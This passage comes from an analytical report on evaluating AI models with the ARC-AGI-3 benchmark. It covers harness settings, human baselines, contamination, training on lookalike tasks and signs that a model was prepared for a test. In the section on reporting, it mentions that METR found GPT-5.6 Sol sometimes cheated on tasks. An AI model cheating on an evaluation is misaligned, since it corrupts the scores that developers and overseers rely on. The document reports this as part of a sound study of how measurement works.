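| Medium | 38.6% | 48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | 40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26,098 |

All four runs had the same training, so the difference of 24 points comes from computation during the test. The higher a run scored, the less it cost, because a model that reasons more about each move finishes in fewer moves and makes fewer requests.

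The cheapest of these runs cost about 475 dollars per game, far more than the roughly 15 to 20 dollars per game that the foundation paid its human testers. Prices are a crude measure of effort and will change, but they show that the same system can look efficient when measured by moves and inefficient when measured by resources.

#### Everything before the first move

The count also leaves out what the system learned beforehand, which can hurt as well as help. In 160 recorded runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout and spent its moves on a theory that had nothing to do with the game. Experience with a truly similar game would have saved moves.

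*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the fewest moves in which an informed player could finish a game from the fewest that first-time players needed. The difference is the number of extra moves that exploration took. A system that needs only half as many moves as the median person may be exploring more cleverly, planning better routes once it understands the game, or exploring less because the game resembles something from its training. The designers reported that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand for them, which suggests that it was working them out. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison of how many moves Astra made before and after it had the rules.

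So a high score is good evidence that a system plays an unfamiliar game efficiently on first contact, but it doesn't show how much data went into building the system. The older grid puzzles are still useful for studying that, because some researchers have built systems for them with almost no outside data. CompressARC, the tiny network that starts each puzzle from random values, gets about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Cognizant's 75-million-parameter model, which also learned only from ARC data, solves about 76% of the public test tasks.

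Vakde considers the benchmark still unsaturated for this purpose. His model scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and Cognizant's scores about 17%, or 22% when eight copies vote. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds 90%, but it trained on a much larger body of text. In the terms of Chollet's formula, the small systems have little experience but a good deal of prior structure, which their designers chose because they knew what the puzzles looked like. Cognizant, for example, built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into its model and multiplied the training puzzles by making altered copies.

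## Running the test on models and on people

After the tasks are written, an examiner has to decide what input a model receives, what information it keeps between moves, which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets, how long it may reason and how much the run may cost. Some of these decisions can change a model's score by tens of points without any change in its ability to learn. The examiner also needs to set rules for people who take the same test.

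### What the settings can add besides learning

A language model receives text or images and returns text. It cannot press a key in a game, and it retains nothing between requests unless software sends the earlier material again. This software, called the harness, sends the model the current screen and some record of the past at each turn, finds the chosen move in the reply and passes it to the game. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can also organise the model's planning, set the number of model calls, and use code to carry out a strategy once the model has found it.

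A harness can therefore contain knowledge its author put there. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human solutions.

Memory is different because a record of the model's own moves and thoughts contains no outside information. If the harness doesn't keep that record, the model has to discover the same rule again, so a low score may come from forgetting.

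Tools can do part of the task for a model, as when a route-finding program does some of the planning. ARC Prize leaves tools off by default, including code execution, and rules out web search because it could leak the hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may still use its own tools behind its developer's interface, where an examiner cannot see them.

Extra attempts give a model more chances to succeed by luck. A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, so an examiner who keeps only the best try reports a much higher score. In a game, a player who remembers the first attempt can also skip the exploration on the second. ARC Prize uses a single run, which prevents examiners from selecting the best try but leaves the score subject to the luck of that run.

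Models use more computation at higher reasoning-effort settings, and examiners cannot always test every setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window left time for only the "high" setting on ARC-AGI-3, so the model's score at the maximum setting is unknown.

A spending limit can make a model's price part of its score. Under a fixed budget, a model that costs twice as much per token gets half as many tokens, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. ARC Prize's testing policy sets the limit at $10,000 per run, but Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it in mid-2026, and so did GPT-6 Astra's published runs at medium effort and above. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries in the foundation's competition run for at most nine hours without a network connection, which excludes any model available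 only over the internet.

### One harness, two games

A team at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 for long games, which quickly fill a model's context window, the text it can take in at once. The harness let the model write Python code to look up and rework parts of its own history. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

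One of the foundation's two conclusions is that neither perception nor the text format was holding the model back, since it could play tr87 through the same interface. That is convincing for tr87, but one game can't establish the same for the others, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark.

The foundation also concludes that an engineered harness does well on games its builders have seen and fails on others. The two results only weakly support this. The foundation says the builders worked with ls20, ft09 and vc33 and had no access to the remaining public games, so tr87 and bp35 should both have been new to them. The Decoder, however, describes the successful case as a known environment, so the builders may have had some exposure to it. If tr87 was new, the harness did carry over to an unseen game.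 The two games also differ in difficulty, since six of 12 human testers finished tr87 and only two of 14 finished bp35. A general memory aid could produce the same pattern by helping wherever memory was the only obstacle.

Later harnesses did well on nearly all the public games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) collected 125 runs using three of these harnesses, and 119 succeeded. One harness stores visual experience for the model to retrieve, another has the model write code that simulates the game, and the third checks such a simulation against replays of earlier moves. Some of the gain may come from the models and coding tools that the harnesses use. *VISTA* (2026), which presents the visual harness, runs Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, each through its company's coding tool. Anyone can study the public games,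 so these results do not show how the harnesses would do on hidden ones.

### Keeping the model's reasoning

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol changed only how the model's history was stored. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 screens.

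OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings.

The model's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% both come from the semi-private games, so neither is a fair comparison for the 38.3%.

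It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are easier. The April 2026 paper calls the public games materially easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two official scores are consistent with that. But ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that the public games are harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private ones.

The comparison is cleaner for GPT-6 Astra, because ARC Prize ran it on the same semi-private games in two setups, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning.

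| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Saving against Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $19,285 | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $18,817 | 54% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $18,147 | 51% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $17,332 | 34% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 points at medium. Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, where the small differences could easily be due to chance. Plausibly, the model under the Standard harness uses most of the extra effort to work out again what it worked out a few moves earlier.

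The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper but still cost at least $315 per game, many times what the foundation paid its human testers. The gap is far wider if the human cost includes only the energy the brain uses, which the foundation estimates at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

### Which kinds of help are fair?

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said its official leaderboard would use no harness. It wanted to measure the model, not the skill of whoever built the software around it, and it argued that a future general AI would not need task-specific help. The foundation would use the same short prompt to tell every model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win.

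But some software has to control what the model remembers, so there was always a minimal harness. OpenAI objected to its default settings. The company trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it argued that the settings, rather than the model, caused much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion.

Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are open to all users of a company's programming interface. Settings would then differ between companies, which he called a potential parity issue but thought acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. There was also a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's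 interface already offered. If it had, the uniform procedure did not treat the two companies' models equally.

The foundation now labels each result with one of the two harnesses and says that they are used to answer different questions. The label is easily lost, however, in summaries such as the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which has a single ARC-AGI-3 column. By November 2026, that table listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or more. A reader needs to know which harness was used before comparing those scores with Astra's 62.7%.

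Chollet's distinction leads to a practical rule, which is to check whether the added part contains knowledge of the task. Retained reasoning contains none, since the same setting would help a model with an unrelated task such as filling in a tax return. A replay of human solutions contains all the knowledge a player needs, and a hint to try each key once contains a little. A component that turns the grid of numbers into a picture is built for the format, but it gives the model only what human players already have.

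The rule can miss knowledge that enters through selection. Suppose a developer tries 32 combinations of general settings and keeps the one that scores best on ARC-AGI-3. None of the settings is specific to the games, but the choice can carry up to five bits of information about them, and the best score is probably partly luck. If a model improves its own harness, no person has supplied a strategy, but the games it practised on still count as experience.

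The Provider Adapter is a fair setting for testing what Astra can do when used as OpenAI intends, but not necessarily for comparing how well two companies' models learn. For that comparison, an examiner would want both models to have equivalent memory, which is hard to check because each company hides its model's reasoning.

### Who the human testers were

The foundation tested members of the public, from varied occupations and without special training, at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's announcement of the human data gives 458. A person played about nine games in a 90-minute session. Players had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. They could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished.

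Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them independently finished every level. It tested 414 candidate games, and the benchmark has 135. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from the selection rule. It is still useful because it shows that the games are not broken and do not require an ability that people lack.

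The rule says much less about the typical person. If one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.26$$

So about a quarter of such games would pass. At one person in five, about 62% would.

### Solvable by people and solved by the typical person

The published data cover 342 plays of the 25 public games, and 145 of those plays (42%) ended with every level complete. In six games most players finished, in four exactly half did, and in the other 15 fewer than half did. All ten players of r11l finished it. Two of the 14 who played bp35 finished it, so the true completion rate for that game could be anywhere from about 4% to 40%.

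OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score about 48%. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games was much closer to an average tester's score than to 100%. To score 100%, a player would have to finish every game at the pace of the median finisher, which few if any people do across many games.

The 42% is also an uncertain measure of what people can do. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit, so many players seem to have given up, and a bonus larger than $5 might have kept them going. Other choices push the rate up. The foundation did not count sessions of 30 moves or fewer as attempts, and it excluded people who abandoned hard games to rush through easier ones because it thought they had misunderstood the incentives. But at $5 per finished game, leaving a hard one early may be a good way to earn more.

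Earlier versions of the test used even smaller groups of people. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and between two and ten people attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2.

### How the baseline moves the score

The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it excludes people who got stuck. Suppose ten people try a level and only three complete it, in 20, 30 and 45 actions. The baseline is 30, so an agent that takes 45 actions scores $(30/45)^2$, or 44%, although it did as well as the third-best person and better than the seven who never finished.

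This matters most on the final levels, which carry the most weight and have the fewest finishers. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so under ARC Prize's rule the slower one's run sets the baseline. The score depends on the square of the baseline, so if that person had needed 10% more actions, every agent below the cap would score 21% more on the level. If the person had needed 20% fewer, those scores would be 36% lower. Averaging over 55 games evens out much of this noise but doesn't remove the effect of leaving out everyone who failed.

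### What people bring with them

Human testers were seeing each game for the first time, but they had seen other games. The design rules excluded cultural symbols but could not stop testers from using what they already knew about how games usually work. For instance, the first level of ls20 gives the player three lives, which anyone who has played arcade games will recognise.

Liu and colleagues asked paid volunteers to think aloud as they played the public games. In 37 of 144 successful runs, or 26%, the player compared something on the screen to something they knew from outside the game. One player took an object in bp35 for a Mario-style teleport pipe, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. AI models with harnesses made such comparisons in a similar share of their successful runs, 22%. The human figure may be too low because people don't say everything they think. Both figures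 leave out runs that failed because of a misleading comparison.

The testing sessions also gave people some practice. By the ninth game of a session, a tester had already played eight others of the same general type with the same controls. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes during a game but doesn't carry them over to the next one. To make "first contact" mean the same thing for people and models, examiners could use only each person's first game, which would require many more testers, or let models keep their notes between games.

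People and models also received the information in different forms. ARC Prize says both got the same prompt and list of available actions, but people saw a coloured picture. OpenAI says the models received a text version of each screen.

### What a report should state

Even small changes to a test can invalidate comparisons between models. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation rewrote its system prompt in mid-2026 to invite models to carry notes forward. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after the change come from slightly different tests.

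Decisions made after a run can matter even more. The organisation METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it sometimes cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts discarded, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

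ARC Prize already publishes much of what another team would need, including its benchmarking code, model settings, replays and costs at public prices. Outsiders can repeat a test on the public games, though only the foundation can repeat one on the hidden games. A full report would state:

- the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort, and any tools the model could use
- the task set, and the version of the scoring rule
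- the full prompt and harness code, including how the harness stores, cuts or summarises the history and what it does with an invalid reply
- whether the people who built or tuned the harness had seen any of the tasks, and how many configurations they tried
- the number of runs and how the examiner combined them
- the limits on moves, time and money, and the treatment of unfinished tasks
- the total cost and the number of tokens used
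- the rule for suspected cheating, with the score under other reasonable rules
- for the human baseline, how many people tried and completed each level, how the examiners recruited and paid them, what practice they had, whom the examiners excluded, and which player set the baseline

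## Checking whether the system was prepared for this kind of task

Even a full account of the test conditions doesn't cover what the developer did before the test. A developer can gain an advantage by obtaining the hidden test items, which is contamination. It can also train on the examples that the test's designers published. Or it can make many similar tasks and train on those, which is a form of domain-specific preparation, meaning training or engineering aimed at a kind of test without using the actual test items. Similarly, an exam candidate could steal the paper, work through past papers, or pay a tutor to write thousands of mock ones.

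Keeping the test items private stops developers from training on them, but not from preparing a model for that kind of task. Designers have to publish some examples so that people know what the test involves, and those examples reveal the format, the typical rules and the sort of reasoning that works. Memorising the public answers won't help a model with the private items, but whatever it learns about the kind of task carries over. A developer can also create similar tasks and train on those, so that the private items resemble ones the model has already practised.

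*ARC-AGI-3* names two of these problems. "Task-specific overfitting" covers any system built with knowledge of the public games and then tested on them. "Domain-specific overfitting" covers systems built to play games of this type in general, either through training on similar games or through strategies written into the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation addresses the first by keeping public-set scores off its official leaderboard, but it has no comparable rule against training on similar games. It intends to report on systems that nobody has specially prepared, but it tests commercial models through an ordinary programming interface, which doesn't show how they were trained.

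### How lookalike training works

The loop that the paper describes needs only a model that can invent tasks and a reliable way to check answers. For grid puzzles, it could run like this:

1. **Generate.** A model writes a short program for a new rule, such as "keep the largest shape and turn it blue". The developer runs it on random grids to produce as many before-and-after pairs as it wants.
2. **Solve.** The model receives three pairs and a fourth "before", without the program, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. It does this many times.
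3. **Verify.** Another program compares each answer with the correct grid, cell by cell.
4. **Train.** The developer discards the failures and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct grids.
5. **Repeat.** The improved model can solve harder puzzles, and perhaps invent them too.

Games are just as easy to check, because the software detects when a player has completed a level. They are harder to make, and the ARC studio built its games by hand, but this work can also be automated. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a short description of a rule into a finished puzzle game. The software writes the rule as code twice, independently, and rejects the rule if the two versions keep giving different results. It then finds every valid solution to each level and discards levels that random play could solve. It rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules and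 97% of candidate levels, leaving 760. All of these games involve drawing a path across a grid, so they are much less varied than the ARC games, but a large developer could afford to build many such generators.

### Why dense coverage replaces adaptation

Suppose every rule in a test consists of two steps, in order, from a list of 200 basic operations. There are then $M = 200^2 = 40{,}000$ possible rules. If a developer generates $n$ tasks at random, the expected share of rules that appear at least once in training is about

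$$1 - e^{-n/M}$$

With a million tasks, each rule appears 25 times on average, and the chance that a given rule never appears is about 1 in 70 billion. During the test, a solver trained on these tasks only has to use the three example pairs to identify which of 40,000 familiar rules applies, which takes about 15 bits of information. A solver that has never practised these rules has to construct the right one from the same three pairs.

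Coverage falls quickly when the designer adds a step. With three steps there are 8 million possible rules, and a million tasks cover only about 12% of them. A model may still succeed on a rule it hasn't practised if it has practised similar ones, so the formula probably understates the benefit of training. Because the public and hidden puzzles in the first two ARC versions were similar, anyone who covered one set densely also covered the other. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the result "knowledge-dependent overfitting" and treats it as a new form of contamination.

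### Sending secret items to the company that runs the model

A company that stores prompts keeps a copy of any hidden items an examiner sends to its servers. For a grid puzzle, the stored copy contains the question and the model's answer but no answer key. A stored game reveals more because it shows which moves completed each level. After one test on the semi-private set, a company that kept everything would have a record of all 55 games, up to the point the model reached in each.

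An examiner can ask the company not to retain the prompts and delay the test until the company agrees. Alberto noted that Anthropic's Fable model was still awaiting its ARC-AGI-3 test when GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%. A policy of storing prompts would be a good reason for such a delay, but Alberto does not say what caused it. ARC Prize later put "Fable-class" models at around 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

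The problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, which examiners can run on their own computers. For other models, examiners can replace the private items regularly. Ning and colleagues designed their generator partly for this purpose. But replacing items with others of the same kind protects only against leaked items.

Concealing the kind of task also gives some protection against lookalike training. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), the model has to choose the best next move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI does not name the game or publish the prompt, any positions or the models' transcripts, so outsiders have nothing to imitate. A company that read the prompts it had stored could still work out the game. The secrecy also prevents readers from judging how new the task is, and models have probably had some practice at the original game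 because it is well known.

### Traces in the model's reasoning

Sometimes a model's reasoning contains information that the prompt did not provide. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the grid puzzles, the prompt gave each grid as rows of digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or say that the digits stood for colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

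Gemini 3 had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training. A model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right once in 90 tries on average. The widely used code for coloured text in computer terminals doesn't explain the match either, because it makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan.

The model could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles, or from the many programs and articles that discuss them. A few web pages would be enough to teach a list of ten colours, so the trace doesn't show that Google trained the model on a million synthetic puzzles. Nor does it show that hidden puzzles leaked, because the public ones use the same code. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the trace as one piece of evidence that frontier models have practised densely on ARC-like tasks, "either incidentally or intentionally". The trace is good evidence that the model had seen ARC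 material, but only weak evidence that it had practised densely.

A model that shows no such traces may still have been trained on this kind of task. Companies hide much of their models' reasoning, and the visible part may not happen to contain any traces. For example, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's notes on one of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but the notes refer to coloured parts by number, so this particular sign could not have appeared in them.

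### The gap between public and private scores

A model that has memorised public items should do better on them than on private ones. According to ARC Prize's pass-or-fail list for the public grid puzzles, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort solved 114 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks (95%) and 395 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks (98.8%). On the semi-private sets, it scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. With 120 tasks in each ARC-AGI-2 set, sampling error alone moves the difference by about 3 points either way, so neither gap is clear evidence of memorising.

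These small gaps aren't evidence against training on lookalike puzzles. Both ARC-AGI-2 sets come from the same distribution, so practice on a million similar puzzles would raise both scores equally.

ARC-AGI-3's public and private games differ by design, so a gap like GPT-5.6 Sol's could come from exposure to the public games or from a difference in difficulty.

A designer can reduce this ambiguity by making the public and private sets similarly difficult. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests whether systems keep learning over a series of games, Moonshot AI's Kimi solves 28% of the levels in both the 25 private games and the public ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, which was not used to choose the games, solves 43% of the private levels and 40% of the public ones. The match is still approximate. When Kimi ran on Moonshot's own servers instead of through an intermediary that routes requests to various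 hosts, it solved 27% of the private levels and 33% of the public ones.

In this benchmark, a lower learning score on the private set counts as a sign of tuning to the public set only if the difference exceeds the uncertainty in both scores. This protects honest entrants from false accusations, but modest tuning will go undetected. On the ten private games held out for the final comparison, a system that has learned nothing can appear by chance to have saved up to 12% or lost up to 14%.

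### Timing against the benchmark's release

A model cannot have been trained for a test if it was finished before anyone but the test's creators knew about it. A later finish date makes such training possible but doesn't show that it happened, since the same date would fit a model whose developer ignored the test.

The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. That date is somewhat unclear, though, because developers had some idea of the format well before the full launch. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, notes that the preview in the summer of 2025 included six games, three of them public.

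The scores rose at about the time one would expect if developers had begun preparing after the launch. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and by late July Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. But steady general improvement could produce a similar jump, because a model gets no credit for a level until it finishes it.

A separate private test of the same skill can help distinguish the two explanations. Scores on both tests should rise over the same months if models are improving in general, but scores on the published test should rise much faster if developers prepared only for that one.

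### Claude Opus 5 and the Witness games

ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The model scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record and 20 times the score of Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that it completed five public games that no model had completed before, four of them at or above human level. It also translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently.

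Anthropic did not explain the gain. The Decoder speculates that the company could have had people label useful moves, mistakes and recoveries in similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and rule discovery. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic did this.

Guanghan Ning, a researcher at Fleet AI, tested Opus 5 that month on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. The model scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and it improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built around common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on data specific to the genre, but his test could not show what data Anthropic had used.

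Stating a rule before the first move is a sign of recognition, as Gemini's colours were, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised ARC in particular. Witness takes its name and some of its rules from *The Witness*, a 2016 video game, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that those rules may have appeared in models' ordinary training text.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results did not rule out a broad improvement in reasoning. A puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and a lower score on one unusual game may be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it scored far lower overall. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

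#### The larger Witness study

Ning and colleagues' September 2026 paper gives a much fuller comparison. It tests 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each. Each model played every game five times, making 85 runs per model. The player draws a path from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. After an invalid path, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. The first five levels are mainly for discovering the rules, and the later ones have larger grids that require more planning.

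Witness scores are calculated with the ARC-AGI-3 formula, but the human baseline comes from members of the Witness team who had not seen the rules, so a score of 30 does not mean the same thing on both tests. The table shows five models' Witness results alongside their ARC-AGI-3 scores under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels | Witness levels solved, of 1,700 |
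|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 1.8 | 203 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 | 262 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 36.4 | 8.3 | 414 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 |

Opus 5 scored 30.6, well below its 43.4 in July, so the games, settings or scoring must have changed between the two tests.

The size of Opus 5's improvement depends on the measure. On the first five levels, which Ning and colleagues use as their main score, it beat Opus 4.8 by about a third. It solved twice as many levels, and its score over all 20 levels was five times as high. Even that is less than the twentyfold rise on ARC-AGI-3, but that rise started from 1.5%, and ratios exaggerate improvements from such a low score.

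The 20-level scores also put the five models in the same order as ARC-AGI-3 does, though the top three are too close for their order to be certain. The five-level scores put them in a different order, since Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but slightly lower on the opening levels of Witness. Those levels test the learning of new rules more directly, because the later ones mostly require planning with rules the player already knows.

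Another experiment confirms that Opus 5's main difficulty is finding the rules. On eight public Witness games, it scored 59.9 without the rules. When Ning and colleagues supplied them, it scored 97.8 and solved all five opening levels in each of 40 runs. So Opus 5 still had trouble with the main skill that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test, even though it led that benchmark by a wide margin.

#### Other explanations for the smaller gain

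Random variation between runs probably does not explain the 7.8-point difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on the opening levels, since the standard deviations over the five repetitions were 2.0 and 4.3 points. The choice of games is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the 85 runs cover only 17 games, all of the same general type.

The format may matter more. In Witness the model receives the board as a labelled text diagram, while in ARC-AGI-3 it has to interpret a raw grid of 4,096 cells. *DiG-bench* (2026) shows that the effect of format could be large. It rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level of all five text versions. The copies were not exact, because some of the original logic is spatial, and five public games are a small sample.

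If Opus 5 had mainly become better at reading raw grids, its score would have risen sharply on ARC-AGI-3 and only a little on Witness. There is some evidence for this explanation, because when Ning and colleagues replaced the text diagram with the raw grid, several models did much worse but Opus 5 was almost unaffected. Opus 5 could have learned to read such grids from practice on ARC lookalikes or through general improvements in handling visual and spatial data.

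Training on one genre of game can also improve a model more broadly. After Ning and colleagues trained a smaller open model on 22 other Witness games, it improved on private games whose rules the training had not covered, and gained an average of 4.1 points on four outside benchmarks. Ning compares this to coding, where developers first trained models to master narrow benchmarks, then trained them on more varied tasks until they became generally useful.

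The evidence therefore suggests that Opus 5 really did get better at unfamiliar puzzles, but by less than ARC-AGI-3 alone would indicate. It does not show how much of the 30.2% came from preparation.

### Small models trained only on ARC puzzles

For some systems, the training data is known. Cognizant's model, which learned only from ARC data, solves about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test tasks with 75 million parameters. Patel estimates that a frontier model has about 67,000 times as many. The 76% score may somewhat overstate the model's ability, because developers can look at the public tasks while they design a system.

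*ARC-AGI-3* claims that no prior knowledge or previously learned heuristics help in solving ARC-AGI-1, which is hard to reconcile with Cognizant's result. CompressARC, which starts each puzzle with no training, solves 20–34%, which is 40 to 55 points below Cognizant's system. The two systems differ in design, so the gap shows only roughly how much practice on other puzzles helps, but it clearly helps a lot. Most of ARC-AGI-1 requires neither broad knowledge nor general reasoning ability, and a score of 76% from a commercial model would not by itself be evidence of either.

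Cognizant's model is very sample-efficient if one counts all the data it has ever processed, which is a tiny fraction of what a language model is trained on. But all of that data concerns one kind of task. The result gives no evidence that the model could quickly learn a different kind, and even on ARC-AGI-2 it scores only about 17%.

Small systems can still do some real learning during the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concludes that training on an individual puzzle at test time can outperform a pretrained model. The small models are most useful for measuring how far openly declared preparation can go. That preparation accounts for most of the available score on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-2 it falls far short of Opus 5's 90.4%. Much more practice on lookalike puzzles, better general reasoning or both could explain the difference.

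### How much each sign can prove

A sign is evidence of preparation only to the extent that it is more likely with preparation than without it. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{prepared}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{not prepared}\mid\text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{prepared})}{P(\text{not prepared})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{prepared})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{not prepared})}$$

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model was prepared, and thinks that 60% of prepared models would gain less on a separate private test, compared with 30% of unprepared models, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. If the model does gain less, the odds that it was prepared rise to two to one, or a probability of 67%. Learning that the model was released after the benchmark hardly changes the odds, because this is true of both prepared and unprepared models of the same generation.

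An evaluator cannot simply multiply these ratios when several signs have a common cause. For example, a model that had become better at reading raw grids could show both a sudden jump on ARC-AGI-3 and a smaller gain on Witness without any special preparation. The developer's training records would be far more informative than any of the signs below.

| Sign | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
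|---|---|---|
| The model uses the benchmark's conventions without being told them | The training data included material about the benchmark | That hidden items leaked, or that the developer trained on lookalikes |
| The model does much better on public items than on private ones of equal difficulty | Memorising of the public items, or tuning to them | That a model with no gap is unprepared, since lookalike training can raise both scores |
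| The model gains much less on a separate private test of the same skill | The improvement varies between tests | Whether training, format or difficulty caused the difference |
| The developer finished the model before the format became public | The developer did not train the model for that test | That a later model is prepared, since a later date shows only that it was possible |
| A small model trained only on the benchmark's puzzles scores well | Preparation is enough to reach that score | That a larger model reached its score in the same way |

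## Experiments in which the training data is known

Outsiders have to infer from indirect signs whether a commercial model was trained on tasks like those in a test, but researchers who train a model themselves know what data they used. They can leave one skill out of the training, check that the model lacks it, and then count the examples the model needs to learn it. They can also train two models that differ only in their training data, so any difference in results is probably due to the data.

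The method takes a lot of computation, because every comparison needs at least one extra model trained from scratch. Most of the models below therefore have between ten million and a few billion parameters, while Patel estimates that a frontier model has about five trillion. Experiments on RLVR, which rewards a model for answers that a program accepts, can use somewhat larger models because researchers start from an open model, measure what it can already do, and control only the training that follows.

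### Withholding one chess skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small language models to predict the next move in records of real chess games, without giving them the rules. In about 7% of positions the player to move is in check, meaning that an enemy piece attacks the king and a legal reply must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. The researchers left these replies in the text but removed them from the training signal. The models could read what players did when in check, but training never corrected their predictions at those points.

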